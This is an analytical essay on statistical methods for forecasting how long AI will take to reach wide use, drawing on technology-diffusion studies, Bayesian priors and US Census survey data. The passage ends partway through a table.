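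The commenter Peter Johnson objected that a lognormal makes extremely short doubling times far too likely. He preferred the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a quantity with a steady drift and random fluctuations takes to reach a threshold. Lifland replied that he had asked an AI model to plot the early-2025 lognormal against an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and that the two looked very similar.

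Johnson then narrowed his objection to the range of 0.5 to 18 months. He argued that this distribution was so wide that its uncertainty, rather than any estimate of the growth rate, produced the early dates. Its average was slower than that of the early-2025 distribution, but its 10th percentile was five times faster.

The numbers support this narrower objection better than the original one. By Johnson's own calculation, the matching inverse Gaussian has a 10th percentile of 0.44 months, slightly faster than the lognormal's 0.5. It also gives a 59% chance of a doubling time under 3 months, compared with 50% for the lognormal. The lognormal is more extreme only for very short doubling times, with a 0.7% chance of one under three days, compared with 0.03% for the inverse Gaussian. Changing the family while keeping the mean and variance would therefore have delayed the forecast little. Narrowing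 the range would have delayed it more, since a lognormal with the same median of 3 months but the relative spread of the early-2025 estimate has a 10th percentile of 1.6 months.

Lifland and his colleagues later paid Johnson $500 for his criticisms. Corrections prompted by Johnson and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median in the simpler of the team's two models from August 2027 to November 2029. That shift includes a nine-month effect from an unrelated coding error, so it doesn't measure the influence of the lognormals. The team replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than its predecessor did, and attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how far AI will speed up AI research before then.

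## Borrowing the spread from larger collections of technologies

Five lags reveal little about how much technologies vary, whichever distribution the forecaster chooses. The forecaster can instead estimate the spread from a larger set of technologies that resemble AI less closely, and use the few close analogues to set the center of the range.

A collection can be a good guide to the spread even if its typical lag is wrong for AI. Suppose every lag in a collection is twice as long as it should be because it is measured from too early a date. The center doubles, but the log spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms of the lags) stays the same, since doubling adds the same amount to every logarithm. Adding the same number of years to every lag does distort the log spread. For example, adding ten years to each of the invented lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years cuts their log spread from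 0.77 to 0.41.

Suppose a large collection has a log spread of 0.9, a figure that is also invented, and the forecaster takes it as the true value. The normal distribution then replaces the t-distribution, and the 90% range from the five lags is

2.328 ± 1.645 × 0.9 × √1.2

This converts to about 2 to 52 years, against 1.7 to 61 when the forecaster estimates the spread from the five lags alone. The gain looks modest because the borrowed spread is larger than the observed 0.77, which offsets much of the benefit of the smaller multiplier. The range also becomes much less sensitive to a single analogue:

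| Analogues | Spread estimated from the analogues | Spread of 0.9 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 30-year case | 1.8 to 33 years | 1.5 to 41 years |
| All five | 1.7 to 61 years | 2.0 to 52 years |
| With a 60-year case added | 1.6 to 120 years | 2.8 to 68 years |

Borrowing the spread requires assuming that AI differs from its close analogues about as much as the technologies in the collection differ from one another. If the right spread were 1.2, ranges made with a spread of 0.9 would contain the next case only 78% of the time, about as often as the plug-in method's ranges do. If the right spread were 0.7, they would contain it 97% of the time and be wider than necessary.

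### Estimating the center and the spread together

A hierarchical model estimates the center and the spread together, and it can also allow for errors in the recorded lags. It has four parts:

1. Each technology has a true log lag, and the recorded log lag varies around it with a known measurement error e.
2. The true log lags vary around a shared center μ with a standard deviation τ, the between-technology spread.
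3. The forecaster gives μ and τ prior distributions and updates them on all the recorded lags.
4. AI's log lag is one more draw from the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

Without measurement error, this is the Bayesian model behind the t interval. With measurement error, the model shrinks each recorded lag toward the center, most strongly for the least reliable records. The weight on a technology's own record is τ²/(τ² + e²). For example, if the 30-year lag has a measurement error e of 0.5 on the log scale, the center is 10.3 years and τ is 0.9, the weight is 0.76 and the model's estimate of that lag is about 23 years.

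To borrow a spread, the forecaster gives the close analogues and the larger collection separate centers but the same τ. Suppose the collection holds 41 technologies with a log spread of 0.9, and every lag is exact. The collection contributes 40 degrees of freedom and the five analogues contribute 4, so the pooled variance is

(40 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.766²)/44 = 0.79

The pooled spread is 0.89, and the 90% range for AI is 2.0 to 53 years. That is almost the same as the range from treating 0.9 as exact, so a collection of 41 independent technologies is large enough for this purpose.

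### Priors for the spread when groups are few

The between-technology spread is the weak point of a hierarchical model, because only the number of technologies determines how precisely it can be estimated. Five technologies recorded in 30 countries each give 150 lags but only five groups. From the five invented lags, a 90% confidence interval for the true log spread runs from 0.50 to 1.8. With 120 independent technologies and an observed spread of 0.9, the interval would run from 0.81 to 1.01.

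The prior on τ therefore matters a lot when there are few groups. The 1/σ prior gives exact coverage when the lags are exact, but it fails when they are measured with error. That error alone could explain the differences between the recorded lags, so the data never rule out a spread of zero. The prior's density rises so steeply near zero that the total probability there is infinite, and the calculation has no valid answer.

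Andrew Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compared priors for the spread using data from eight experiments in coaching students for the SAT, an American college admission test. A common default at the time was an inverse-gamma distribution for the variance, with both parameters set to a very small number. Gelman found that when the data allow a spread near zero, the result depends on which small number the analyst picks, even though the prior looks vague. A uniform prior on the standard deviation worked well for these data.

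Gelman then kept only the first three schools, where coaching had estimated effects of 28, 8 and −3 points. Under the uniform prior, the distribution for the spread had a long right tail, with substantial probability on differences between schools far larger than anyone would expect from coaching. Gelman replaced the uniform prior with a half-Cauchy, which puts half its probability below a chosen scale, here 25 points, and declines slowly above it. This removed most of the implausible tail. Gelman advised starting with the uniform prior, but using something like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

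The same thing happens with lags. With only the invented lags of 7, 9 and 15 years, the 1/σ prior gives a 90% range of 2.6 to 36 years, a uniform prior on the spread gives about two months to 540 years, and a borrowed spread of 0.9 gives 1.8 to 54 years. The choice of prior and the borrowed spread both matter even more with three analogues than they did with five.

### Hierarchical models of new products

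Marketing researchers used these models early on because companies want to forecast a product's sales before it has any. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, proposed a hierarchical model that uses the adoption of earlier products to forecast that of related new ones. Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022), in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, call it a tour de force because it predates the simulation methods that now make such models easy to fit. They also describe a 2003 model by Lee and colleagues that used sales of earlier music albums to set the market potential of new ones. Albums suit this approach because there are many of them and they sell through similar channels.

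Hoffreumon and Labhard's own model, published in a European Central Bank working paper, covers 14 digital technologies in 30 countries from 2005 to 2020. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve in each country, with its own timing, speed and ceiling. The speed is the sum of a technology part and a country part, and the technology part matters much more. When a technology is completely new, the model estimates its timing and speed by combining those of earlier technologies. Hoffreumon and Labhard prefer this to media forecasts that depend on one person's view of which innovation the new one resembles. They use a vague prior for the ceiling instead, because they see no reason why new technologies should all suit the same share of the population.

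They found that technologies and countries differed mainly in when adoption happened and less in how far it eventually went. Late adopters didn't catch up by adopting faster, at least for business technologies. The model has up to 420 curves but only 14 technologies, which limits what an AI forecaster can borrow from it. All 14 are digital and the data cover the same 16 years, so they probably understate how much technologies vary in general.

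### Priors from earlier clinical trials

Medical statisticians regularly face a similar problem and have developed ways to limit how much they borrow. A new drug trial needs a control group, and earlier trials have often given the same control treatment to similar patients. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) explains that using the earlier results can reduce the number of control patients needed, which makes a trial shorter and more ethical.

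A meta-analytic-predictive prior is a hierarchical model's prediction for the control group of a new trial. Because earlier trials differ from one another, their patients count for much less than new ones would. Suppose patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true averages of trials have a standard deviation of 2, and there are five earlier trials, each so large that its average is known exactly. The prediction for the new trial's average then has a variance of 2² × (1 + 1/5) = 4.8. An average of N new patients has a variance of 100/N, so the five trials provide only as much information as about 21 new patients, even if they enrolled thousands. For the same reason, measuring old adoption lags more precisely soon stops helping an AI forecaster.

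The prior can still mislead if the new trial differs from all the earlier ones. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) dealt with this in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, by mixing in a vague distribution:

robust prior = (1 − w) × prior from earlier cases + w × vague prior

Here w is the probability that the new case doesn't belong with the old ones. For AI's lag, a forecaster might give 80% weight to the distribution with a 90% range of 2 to 52 years and 20% to a lognormal with the same center and a log spread of 2.5. The 90% range then widens to about 1.2 to 89 years, and the chance of a lag over 52 years rises from 5% to 9%.

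The mixture also appropriately gives less weight to the old technologies when AI spreads at a surprising speed. Suppose AI reaches wide use in a first industry after six months, and the forecaster expects other industries to resemble it. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on the vague part rises from 20% to 84%, so the old technologies have little influence on the forecast for the next industry. If the first industry had taken ten years, the weight on the vague part would have fallen to 9%.

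Until such evidence arrives, the forecaster has to choose both w and the width of the vague part by judgment. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) covers how to choose these settings, and *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) cites several later variants, including a mixture that adapts to the data. A related method lets individual old cases fall outside the group. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) applies it to sets of nine and seven earlier trials. In the lag example, this method would let a forecaster keep a doubtful analogue, such as the stationary steam engine, without giving it full influence on the center.

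### Discounting old data with an exponent

The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000), discounts old data directly:

prior after the old data ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior

An exponent a of 0 discards the old data and an exponent of 1 counts them in full. For normal data, 100 old observations with an exponent of 0.1 carry the weight of 10.

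Applying an exponent of 0.1 to the spread reduces the 40 degrees of freedom from the 41-technology collection to 4. Together with the five lags, these give a 90% range of 1.9 to 56 years, compared with 2.0 to 53 at full weight. Even a heavily discounted collection therefore provides much of the benefit. This helps because nobody knows the right exponent, and a forecaster who doubts that the collection is relevant can use a low one and widen the range only slightly. A forecaster who also estimates the center from the discounted collection still has to add the between-technology spread to predict AI's own lag.

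A few observations of the new case can help to set the discount. In *Construction of an informative hierarchical prior for a small sample*, Launay, Philippe and Lamarche (2018) forecast electricity demand for a population with only a short record, using a long record from another population. The posterior distribution from the long record was too narrow to reuse as the prior, because the long record determined the old population's parameters almost exactly and the few new observations couldn't correct for differences between the populations. They instead multiplied each old parameter by an uncertain similarity coefficient, centered on 1, and estimated the coefficients from the short record. This substantially improved predictions on French electricity data.

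A forecaster with no completed AI lag has no record for updating the similarity coefficients, so they would stay at their prior values. Falconer and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which a company wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. Breaches at other companies are only vaguely relevant, and the company would change the system after its own first breach, so the old prior might no longer apply. AI systems also change while people are adopting them.

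### A collection of 120 completed adoption curves

The most thorough recent attempt to learn from a large collection is by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They gathered 1,362 records of technologies spreading, cut off any final decline, and then applied a series of filters:

| What a record needed to stay in | Records removed |
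|---|---|
| At least 10 observations | 404 |
| Use above 80% of the estimated ceiling | 290 |
| At least 5 observations below 35% of the ceiling | 211 |
| The best record for its technology | 302 |
| A clear ceiling, usable data and an actual technology | 34 |
| No near-duplicate in the set | 1 |

The remaining 120 technologies include canals, mobile phones and medieval monasteries. Removing the 34 records in the fifth row involved some subjective judgment. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis that contains a longer version of the study, reports similar results when most of those records are kept.

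Each technology follows a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, an S-curve that biologists also use for growth. Use Y grows each year at a rate of

k × (1 − (Y/L)^β)

where k is the initial growth rate, L is the ceiling and β sets the shape. With β = 1 the curve is the logistic, which is symmetrical. The study uses β = 2/3 for every technology, so that growth in absolute terms peaks at about 46% of the ceiling and the slowdown takes longer than the rise. Once each curve is rescaled for its own k, L and timing, this single shape explains 93% of the variance.

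The technologies therefore differ mainly in speed, and those differences suggest a value for the borrowed spread. With β = 2/3, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 5.9/k years. Technologies outside information and communication had a median k of 0.21, which implies 28 years. Wagenvoort reports that the rates roughly follow an exponential distribution above a minimum of 0.04. With a median of 0.21, such a distribution puts 90% of technologies between about 8 and 112 years, a log spread of about 0.8.

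Some of that 0.8 spread reflects age, because newer technologies in this collection diffused faster. The year of first observation accounts for 48% of the variance in the log rates. Among technologies of the same age, the log spread would be about 0.6, which gives a 90% range of 3.5 to 30 years when combined with the five invented lags. I expect 0.6 to be too low for an AI forecast. A recent technology could enter the collection only if it had already reached 80% of its ceiling, so recent slow ones are missing. Both 0.8 and 0.6 also describe only the time from 10% to 90%, so they leave out any variation in the years before a technology takes off.

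### How well the curves forecast

The study tested its forecasts by hiding the later part of each record. For 68 technologies, there were enough observations to make a forecast from the point where the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling. The median error was less than a factor of two at every later stage, in some cases as much as a century ahead. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve was more accurate than the logistic throughout, and the Gompertz curve, another common choice, gave forecasts that were much too low.

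These errors are in the level of use, whereas an adoption lag is measured in years. While growth is still nearly exponential at a yearly rate k, a factor of two in the level is equivalent to ln(2)/k years, which is about 3 years when k is 0.21 and about 14 years when k is 0.05.

The test was also easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the 5% point can be identified only in hindsight. For solar power, which is still growing almost exponentially, the thesis puts current use at between 0.3% and 14% of the ceiling. The solar forecasts for 2050 are therefore wide, with a 90% range of about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year in the working paper's abstract and 13 to 470 in the thesis. For wind, whose growth has begun to slow, both give 4 to 17.

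The study gives every technology the same prior for the ceiling, expressed as a multiple of current use, and the most likely multiple is 36. Wagenvoort acknowledges that this prior dominates the forecast when the data cover only the first 1% of the curve. Forecasts of the final level made at the 5% point were more accurate than those made at 10% or 25%, even though they used less data. Wagenvoort suspects that the wide prior on the ceiling is responsible. A prior that depends on the technology's stage reduced these errors.

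The forecast ranges were too narrow at first, especially at the upper end. At the 5% point, the model's typical estimate of k was about 25% lower than the value from the full record, so use often grew beyond the high percentiles of the forecast. Wagenvoort corrected this by stretching each forecast around its median m. A value y above the median becomes

m × (y/m)^w

and values below the median use √w in place of w. The backtests gave w = 1.93 at the 5% point, rising to 3.58 at 25% and falling to 1.73 at 50%. With w = 1.93, an upper limit of three times the median becomes 8.3 times the median, and a lower limit of a third of the median becomes a little over a fifth.

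The correction was large but still left errors. For forecasts from the 5% point, it reduced the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 30 percentage points to 14. The result was nearly the same when Wagenvoort tested each technology with a correction fitted to the others, so the improvement doesn't come from overfitting. On artificial data that followed the model exactly, w was only about 1.1, so most of the overconfidence came from differences between the model and real technologies. A forecaster who borrows a spread from a fitted model can expect a similar problem, even with 120 cases.

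The study can inform only part of an estimate of AI's adoption lag. Its forecasts need at least five observations of a technology already in use, so they don't cover the time between a demonstration and take-off. The estimate for that period has to come from the close analogues. Like most published lists, the study also leaves out failures, and it excludes technologies that are still growing. Its filters removed carbon capture and storage, for example, because it had fewer than 15 observations worldwide and showed no sign of leveling off.

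## Adjusting the range for how AI differs

The ranges so far assume that AI belongs to the same population of technologies as its analogues, which many forecasters don't believe. Some expect AI to spread much faster than electricity or the personal computer did, while others expect regulation and liability to keep it just as slow. A forecaster can build such a belief into the prior by shifting the range, widening it, or mixing two distributions.

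### Shift, widen or mix

The forecaster shifts the center by dividing every lag by a stated factor, which critics can then dispute. The log-t from the five invented lags has a median of 10.3 years and a 90% range of 1.7 to 61 years. If AI spreads twice as fast as its analogues, the median becomes 5.1 years and the range becomes 0.9 to 31 years.

The drawback is that the shifted range is as wide as before in relative terms, as though the forecaster knew the factor exactly. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, dividing by two raises the chance that its lag exceeds the top of the range from 5% to 13%, and dividing by four raises it to 33%. The evidence that lags have shortened historically is much weaker for wide use than for first arrival in a country, so it is a doubtful basis for choosing the factor.

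Widening the range suits a forecaster who thinks AI is different but doesn't know in which direction. Suppose they are 90% sure that AI's lag differs from what the analogues suggest by no more than a factor of 5 either way. On the log scale, that means a standard deviation of ln(5)/1.645, or 0.98. The borrowed spread of 0.9, an invented figure, already gives the prediction error a standard deviation of 0.9 × √1.2, or 0.99. Adding the squares of the two and taking the root gives a total standard deviation of 1.39, which widens the 90% range from 2–52 years to about 1–101. A factor of 2 would widen the original range only to 1.8–60 years, because the differences among ordinary technologies are already larger than that.

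Widening the range adds probability at both ends. The factor of 5 raises the chance of a lag over 52 years from 5% to 12%, even if all the forecaster's reasons for doubt suggested that AI would be faster.

A mixture keeps the two possibilities separate. Suppose there is a 70% probability that AI is like the analogues, in which case the log-t applies. There is a 30% probability that it isn't, and its lag then follows a lognormal with a median of 2 years and a 90% range of 6 months to 8 years. The weights and the second distribution are also invented. The chance of a lag of 5 years or less is

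0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 86% = 41%

The other probabilities combine in the same way:

| | AI is like the analogues | AI is different | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years or less | 6% | 50% | 19% |
| 5 years or less | 22% | 86% | 41% |
| 10 years or less | 49% | 97% | 63% |
| Over 30 years | 13% | 0.07% | 9% |
| Median | 10.3 years | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| 90% range | 1.7 to 61 years | 0.5 to 8 years | 0.8 to 47 years |

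The mixture makes short lags much more likely without ruling out long ones. Later evidence can also move weight from one part to the other, as with the robust priors used in clinical trials. However, the mixture requires three more inputs (the weight and the center and width of the second distribution), and five old technologies can't help estimate any of them. Each extra ten percentage points of weight on the fast part adds about six points to the chance of a lag of 5 years or less, so the forecaster needs to justify the weight.

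### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his paper with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades." *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post about the paper, describes the four steps behind this view. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use the products, and organizations, laws and norms then adapt to them. Each step depends on the one before, but earlier steps also need feedback from later ones. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads.

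Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behavior and organizations can work out new business models. If so, a more capable model doesn't necessarily shorten the lag.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. They found that most still rely on regression and other decades-old statistical techniques. Organizations rarely used more complex methods such as random forests and never used transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic, which seemed accurate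 in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario, responds that these are the wrong users to look at because the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool needed meetings, a contract, technical integration and staff training. A doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone, and the post cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure apparently covers only doctors who already used language models, so the share of all doctors would be lower.

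The reply is convincing about how soon individuals start using AI, but it applies less to liability. A doctor who consults a chatbot remains responsible for the decision. A hospital that wants the system to decide on its own still has to satisfy regulators and insurers, and the old analogues seem most relevant to that step.

### The case for a much shorter lag

The AI Futures Project's positive case has two parts. The first is that AI needs little new infrastructure, because it is general and enough like a human assistant to fit into existing work. A lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. The post cites surveys in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help write code and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project concedes that industry has more barriers, because companies may have to build robots and refit factories.

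The other part is that AI can speed up its own deployment. AI companies face little regulation of their internal work and know how to use their own models, so they can adopt each one quickly. If they build systems far more capable than people, those systems could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The post also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. That isn't evidence that AI has shortened any approval process, so the argument that AI removes obstacles still rests on a forecast of what future systems will be able to do.

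The usual response to the first part is that using AI is different from reorganizing work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that the hours spent using AI will rise quickly anyway.

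More recent surveys still find widespread adoption but light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

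Light use doesn't have to mean that firms are slow or reluctant. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a theoretical model from a venture-capital firm, shows how rapid progress can itself delay full deployment. A firm that deploys today pays a cost it can't recover, and its system captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements in AI (this ρ is unrelated to the correlation between analogues). A firm that waits can buy the better technology later, but only if doing so is profitable. Leaving aside what the firm learns by deploying, faster expected progress favors waiting whenever

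probability that later deployment is profitable > ρ

Suppose a firm thinks there is an 80% chance that deployment will pay next year, and that a system installed now would capture half of the improvement. Because 80% is greater than half, news of faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now. A small trial may be better than either, because the firm learns without committing itself. Most surveys would count such trials as AI use, so rapid progress could raise measured adoption while delaying the reorganization that many forecasts are about. However, the model is not based on data, and the result reverses if firms can upgrade their systems cheaply.

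The two sides are also partly forecasting different quantities. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with effects across the economy, while the AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. It also expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, after which the limits observed in today's systems would no longer apply. If a lag ends when AI companies use a new model internally, a mixture should put most of its weight on the fast part, but if it ends when AI is used in a tenth of all working hours, the evidence so far supports keeping most of the weight on the analogues. Someone who expects self-improvement soon will disagree, mainly because of a forecast about capability rather than evidence about adoption.

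### What the US figures on firms measure

The best official record of AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and returns to each business every twelve weeks. The question always refers to the last two weeks, but the Bureau has changed the rest of the wording twice:

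| What the Bureau asked about | Reference period | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | Early November 2025 to October 4, 2026 | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI," formerly called AI, in any business function | October 5 to November 1, 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

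The first row's figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The rest come from a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which a consultancy compiled from the Census data. The original question excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A forecaster who joined the first two rows into one curve would see adoption jump by about seven percentage points in late 2025, even though only the question had changed.

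The second change followed an executive order that renamed AI in federal documents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, although nobody has established that the new name caused this. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small drop in the headline figure is weak evidence of a slowdown.

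Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison's averages for autumn 2026 are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

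In Kent Applied's table, AI use in health care and social assistance was 27.6% for the two weeks ending October 4, slightly above the national figure. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Bengio and colleagues describe AI worldwide as already useful in healthcare but applied at highly uneven rates. They also reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Because this measures capability, it helps a forecaster date when a lag starts but not when it ends.

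### Why users, firms and hours give different lags

At least 700 million people, about 9% of the world's population, use leading AI systems such as ChatGPT each week. That count includes people who ask a single question and people who never use AI at work. Measuring adoption by the share of firms that use AI has different weaknesses. A company of thousands can count as a user because of one employee, and a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000.

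Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds a large gap between individual and firm measures of AI use, even for work. In late 2025, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for their jobs, while about 18% of firms reported using any AI. Workers who use a chatbot without telling their employer may explain part of the gap, and the concentration of employment in large firms probably explains more.

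If the clock starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, each definition of wide use gives a different lag:

| Definition of wide use | When the US reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of adults use generative AI | By August 2024 | Under 2 years |
| 30% of firms, weighted by employment | By January 2026 | About 3 years or less |
| 25% of firms, unweighted | Around November 2026 | About 4 years |
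| 50% of firms, unweighted | Not yet | More than 4 years |
| 10% of work hours | Not by August 2024 | More than 1.7 years |

A forecaster who cites the first row to show that people are adopting AI quickly has to compare it with equally light use of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor object on these grounds to the common comparison with the personal computer, which 20% of US adults had adopted within three years. A PC cost far more than access to a chatbot, and its buyers may have used it for many more hours.

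The start date is also questionable because the Census Bureau's question covers older kinds of AI, such as voice recognition, so some firms in the third row were using AI before ChatGPT existed. Full integration would take longer still. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the businesses surveyed had been through a Goldman Sachs training program, so they don't represent small businesses in general.

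### Updating on the years that have passed

Time without wide use is evidence even when no adoption data are available. After t years, the forecaster drops the probability of every lag up to t and rescales the rest so that it adds up to 100%. If F(x) is the prior probability of a lag of x years or less, the updated probability is

(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The log-t distribution from the five invented lags gives a 49% chance of a lag of ten years or less and a 22% chance of five years or less. If five years pass without wide use, the chance of wide use by year ten is (0.489 − 0.220)/(1 − 0.220), or 34%. The 90% range moves from 1.7–61 years to 5.7–74 years. The upper end rises because lags of five years or less are ruled out, so long lags account for more of the probability.

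| Years without wide use | Chance of wide use in the next five years | Median total lag | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 10.3 years | 10.3 years |
| 5 | 34% | 13.2 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 | 34% | 18.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 20 | 26% | 33 years | 13 years |

For the first few years, the expected wait for wide use gets shorter as time passes. If AI is still not in wide use after that, it becomes more likely that AI is one of the slow technologies, and the expected wait grows. The researcher Tom Davidson has applied similar reasoning to the years that have passed without AGI.

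The update has a larger effect on the mixture. The fast part gives only a 14% chance of a lag over five years, while the log-t gives 78%. Five years without wide use therefore cuts the weight on the fast part from 30% to 7% and lowers the chance of a lag of ten years or less from 63% to 38%. The mixture's forecast is then nearly the same as the log-t's alone, so a mistake in the original weight matters much less.

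The lag for a system that can run a project unaided starts when such a system first appears, so a forecaster who counted from ChatGPT's release would wrongly rule out lags of up to several years. The update also assumes that the forecaster knows only whether AI has passed the threshold, but the Census series gives the level of use and how fast it is growing.

### Why early data say little about the ceiling

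An S-curve fitted to the Census series may give a poor forecast of when half of all firms will use AI. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that such curves often fit past data well but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it, because data from the growth phase contain little information about the term that slows growth.

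The formula for the logistic, the simplest S-curve, shows why. With ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint t₀, use at time t is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Well before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and use is approximately L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). The data can then determine k and the product L × e^(−kt₀), but not L itself. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint ln(2)/k years later (only 1.4 years when k is 0.5 per year) hardly changes the early part of the curve.

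The Census figures have the same problem. One logistic with a ceiling of 100% of firms and another with a ceiling of 50% can both pass through the 17.3% for November 2025 and the 24.6% for October 2026. Between those dates, the curves are never more than about 0.2 percentage points apart. The survey's estimate once fell by 1.4 points from one two-week period to the next, so the survey is too imprecise to separate them. But by October 2030, the first curve reaches 71% of firms and the second 47%. The second never passes half of all firms, while the first does so around the end of 2028, about six years after ChatGPT's release.

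The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from evidence other than the curve. The Kommersant article *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports an OECD projection that about 45% of firms in member countries will use AI by the end of the decade, up from 20.3% in 2025. That is close to the lower curve, although it covers many more countries than the United States. The Census Bureau also asks firms that don't use AI why they don't. If they see no use for it, that suggests a lower ceiling than if they are only waiting for better products, but their answers could change as AI improves.

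Over shorter periods, a forecaster can use firms' own expectations instead of a curve. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and so far their answers have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026). Around the end of that year, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. In July 2026, actual use was between 21% and 22%.

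## Judging whether a few analogues are enough

The number of analogues a forecaster needs depends on the decision. Three may be enough to decide whether to start a cheap program, but even thirty may be too few for an expensive one. To judge whether there are enough, a forecaster can check how much another case would add, how much the result depends on each case, and whether the remaining uncertainty affects the decision.

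### What another analogue adds

A 90% range for the next case extends t × √(1 + 1/n) standard deviations to either side of the average, a multiplier that depends only on n, the number of cases. The table applies it to the center and log spread of five hypothetical lags (4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years), keeping both fixed as the number of technologies changes.

| Analogues | Multiplier | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
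| 2 | 7.7 | 10 days to 3,800 years |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.8 to 136 years |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 to 77 years |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.7 to 61 years |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 54 years |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.4 to 45 years |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 to 40 years |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 2.9 to 36 years |

Two analogues are nearly useless on their own, and adding a third helps more than all later ones combined. The fifth lowers the upper end by 16 years, and the sixth lowers it by another 7. No number of analogues brings the upper end below 36 years, because the technologies themselves differ.

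Once a forecaster has five or six analogues, their relevance usually matters more than their number. Suppose a forecaster with five analogues adds five more that tend to take twice as long, perhaps because they needed new infrastructure. The center rises by a factor of about 1.4. Even if the spread stays the same, the upper end becomes 63 years, slightly higher than with five.

Counting near-duplicates separately also overstates the number of distinct analogues. If the forecaster merges the three shortest invented lags into one case, as in the earlier example of related digital technologies, the 90% range widens to 1.1–183 years.

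### Leaving out one analogue at a time

A forecaster can remove each technology in turn and recalculate to see how much the result depends on it. The last column is for a decision discussed below.

| Lag left out | 90% range from the rest | Chance of a lag of 10 years or less |
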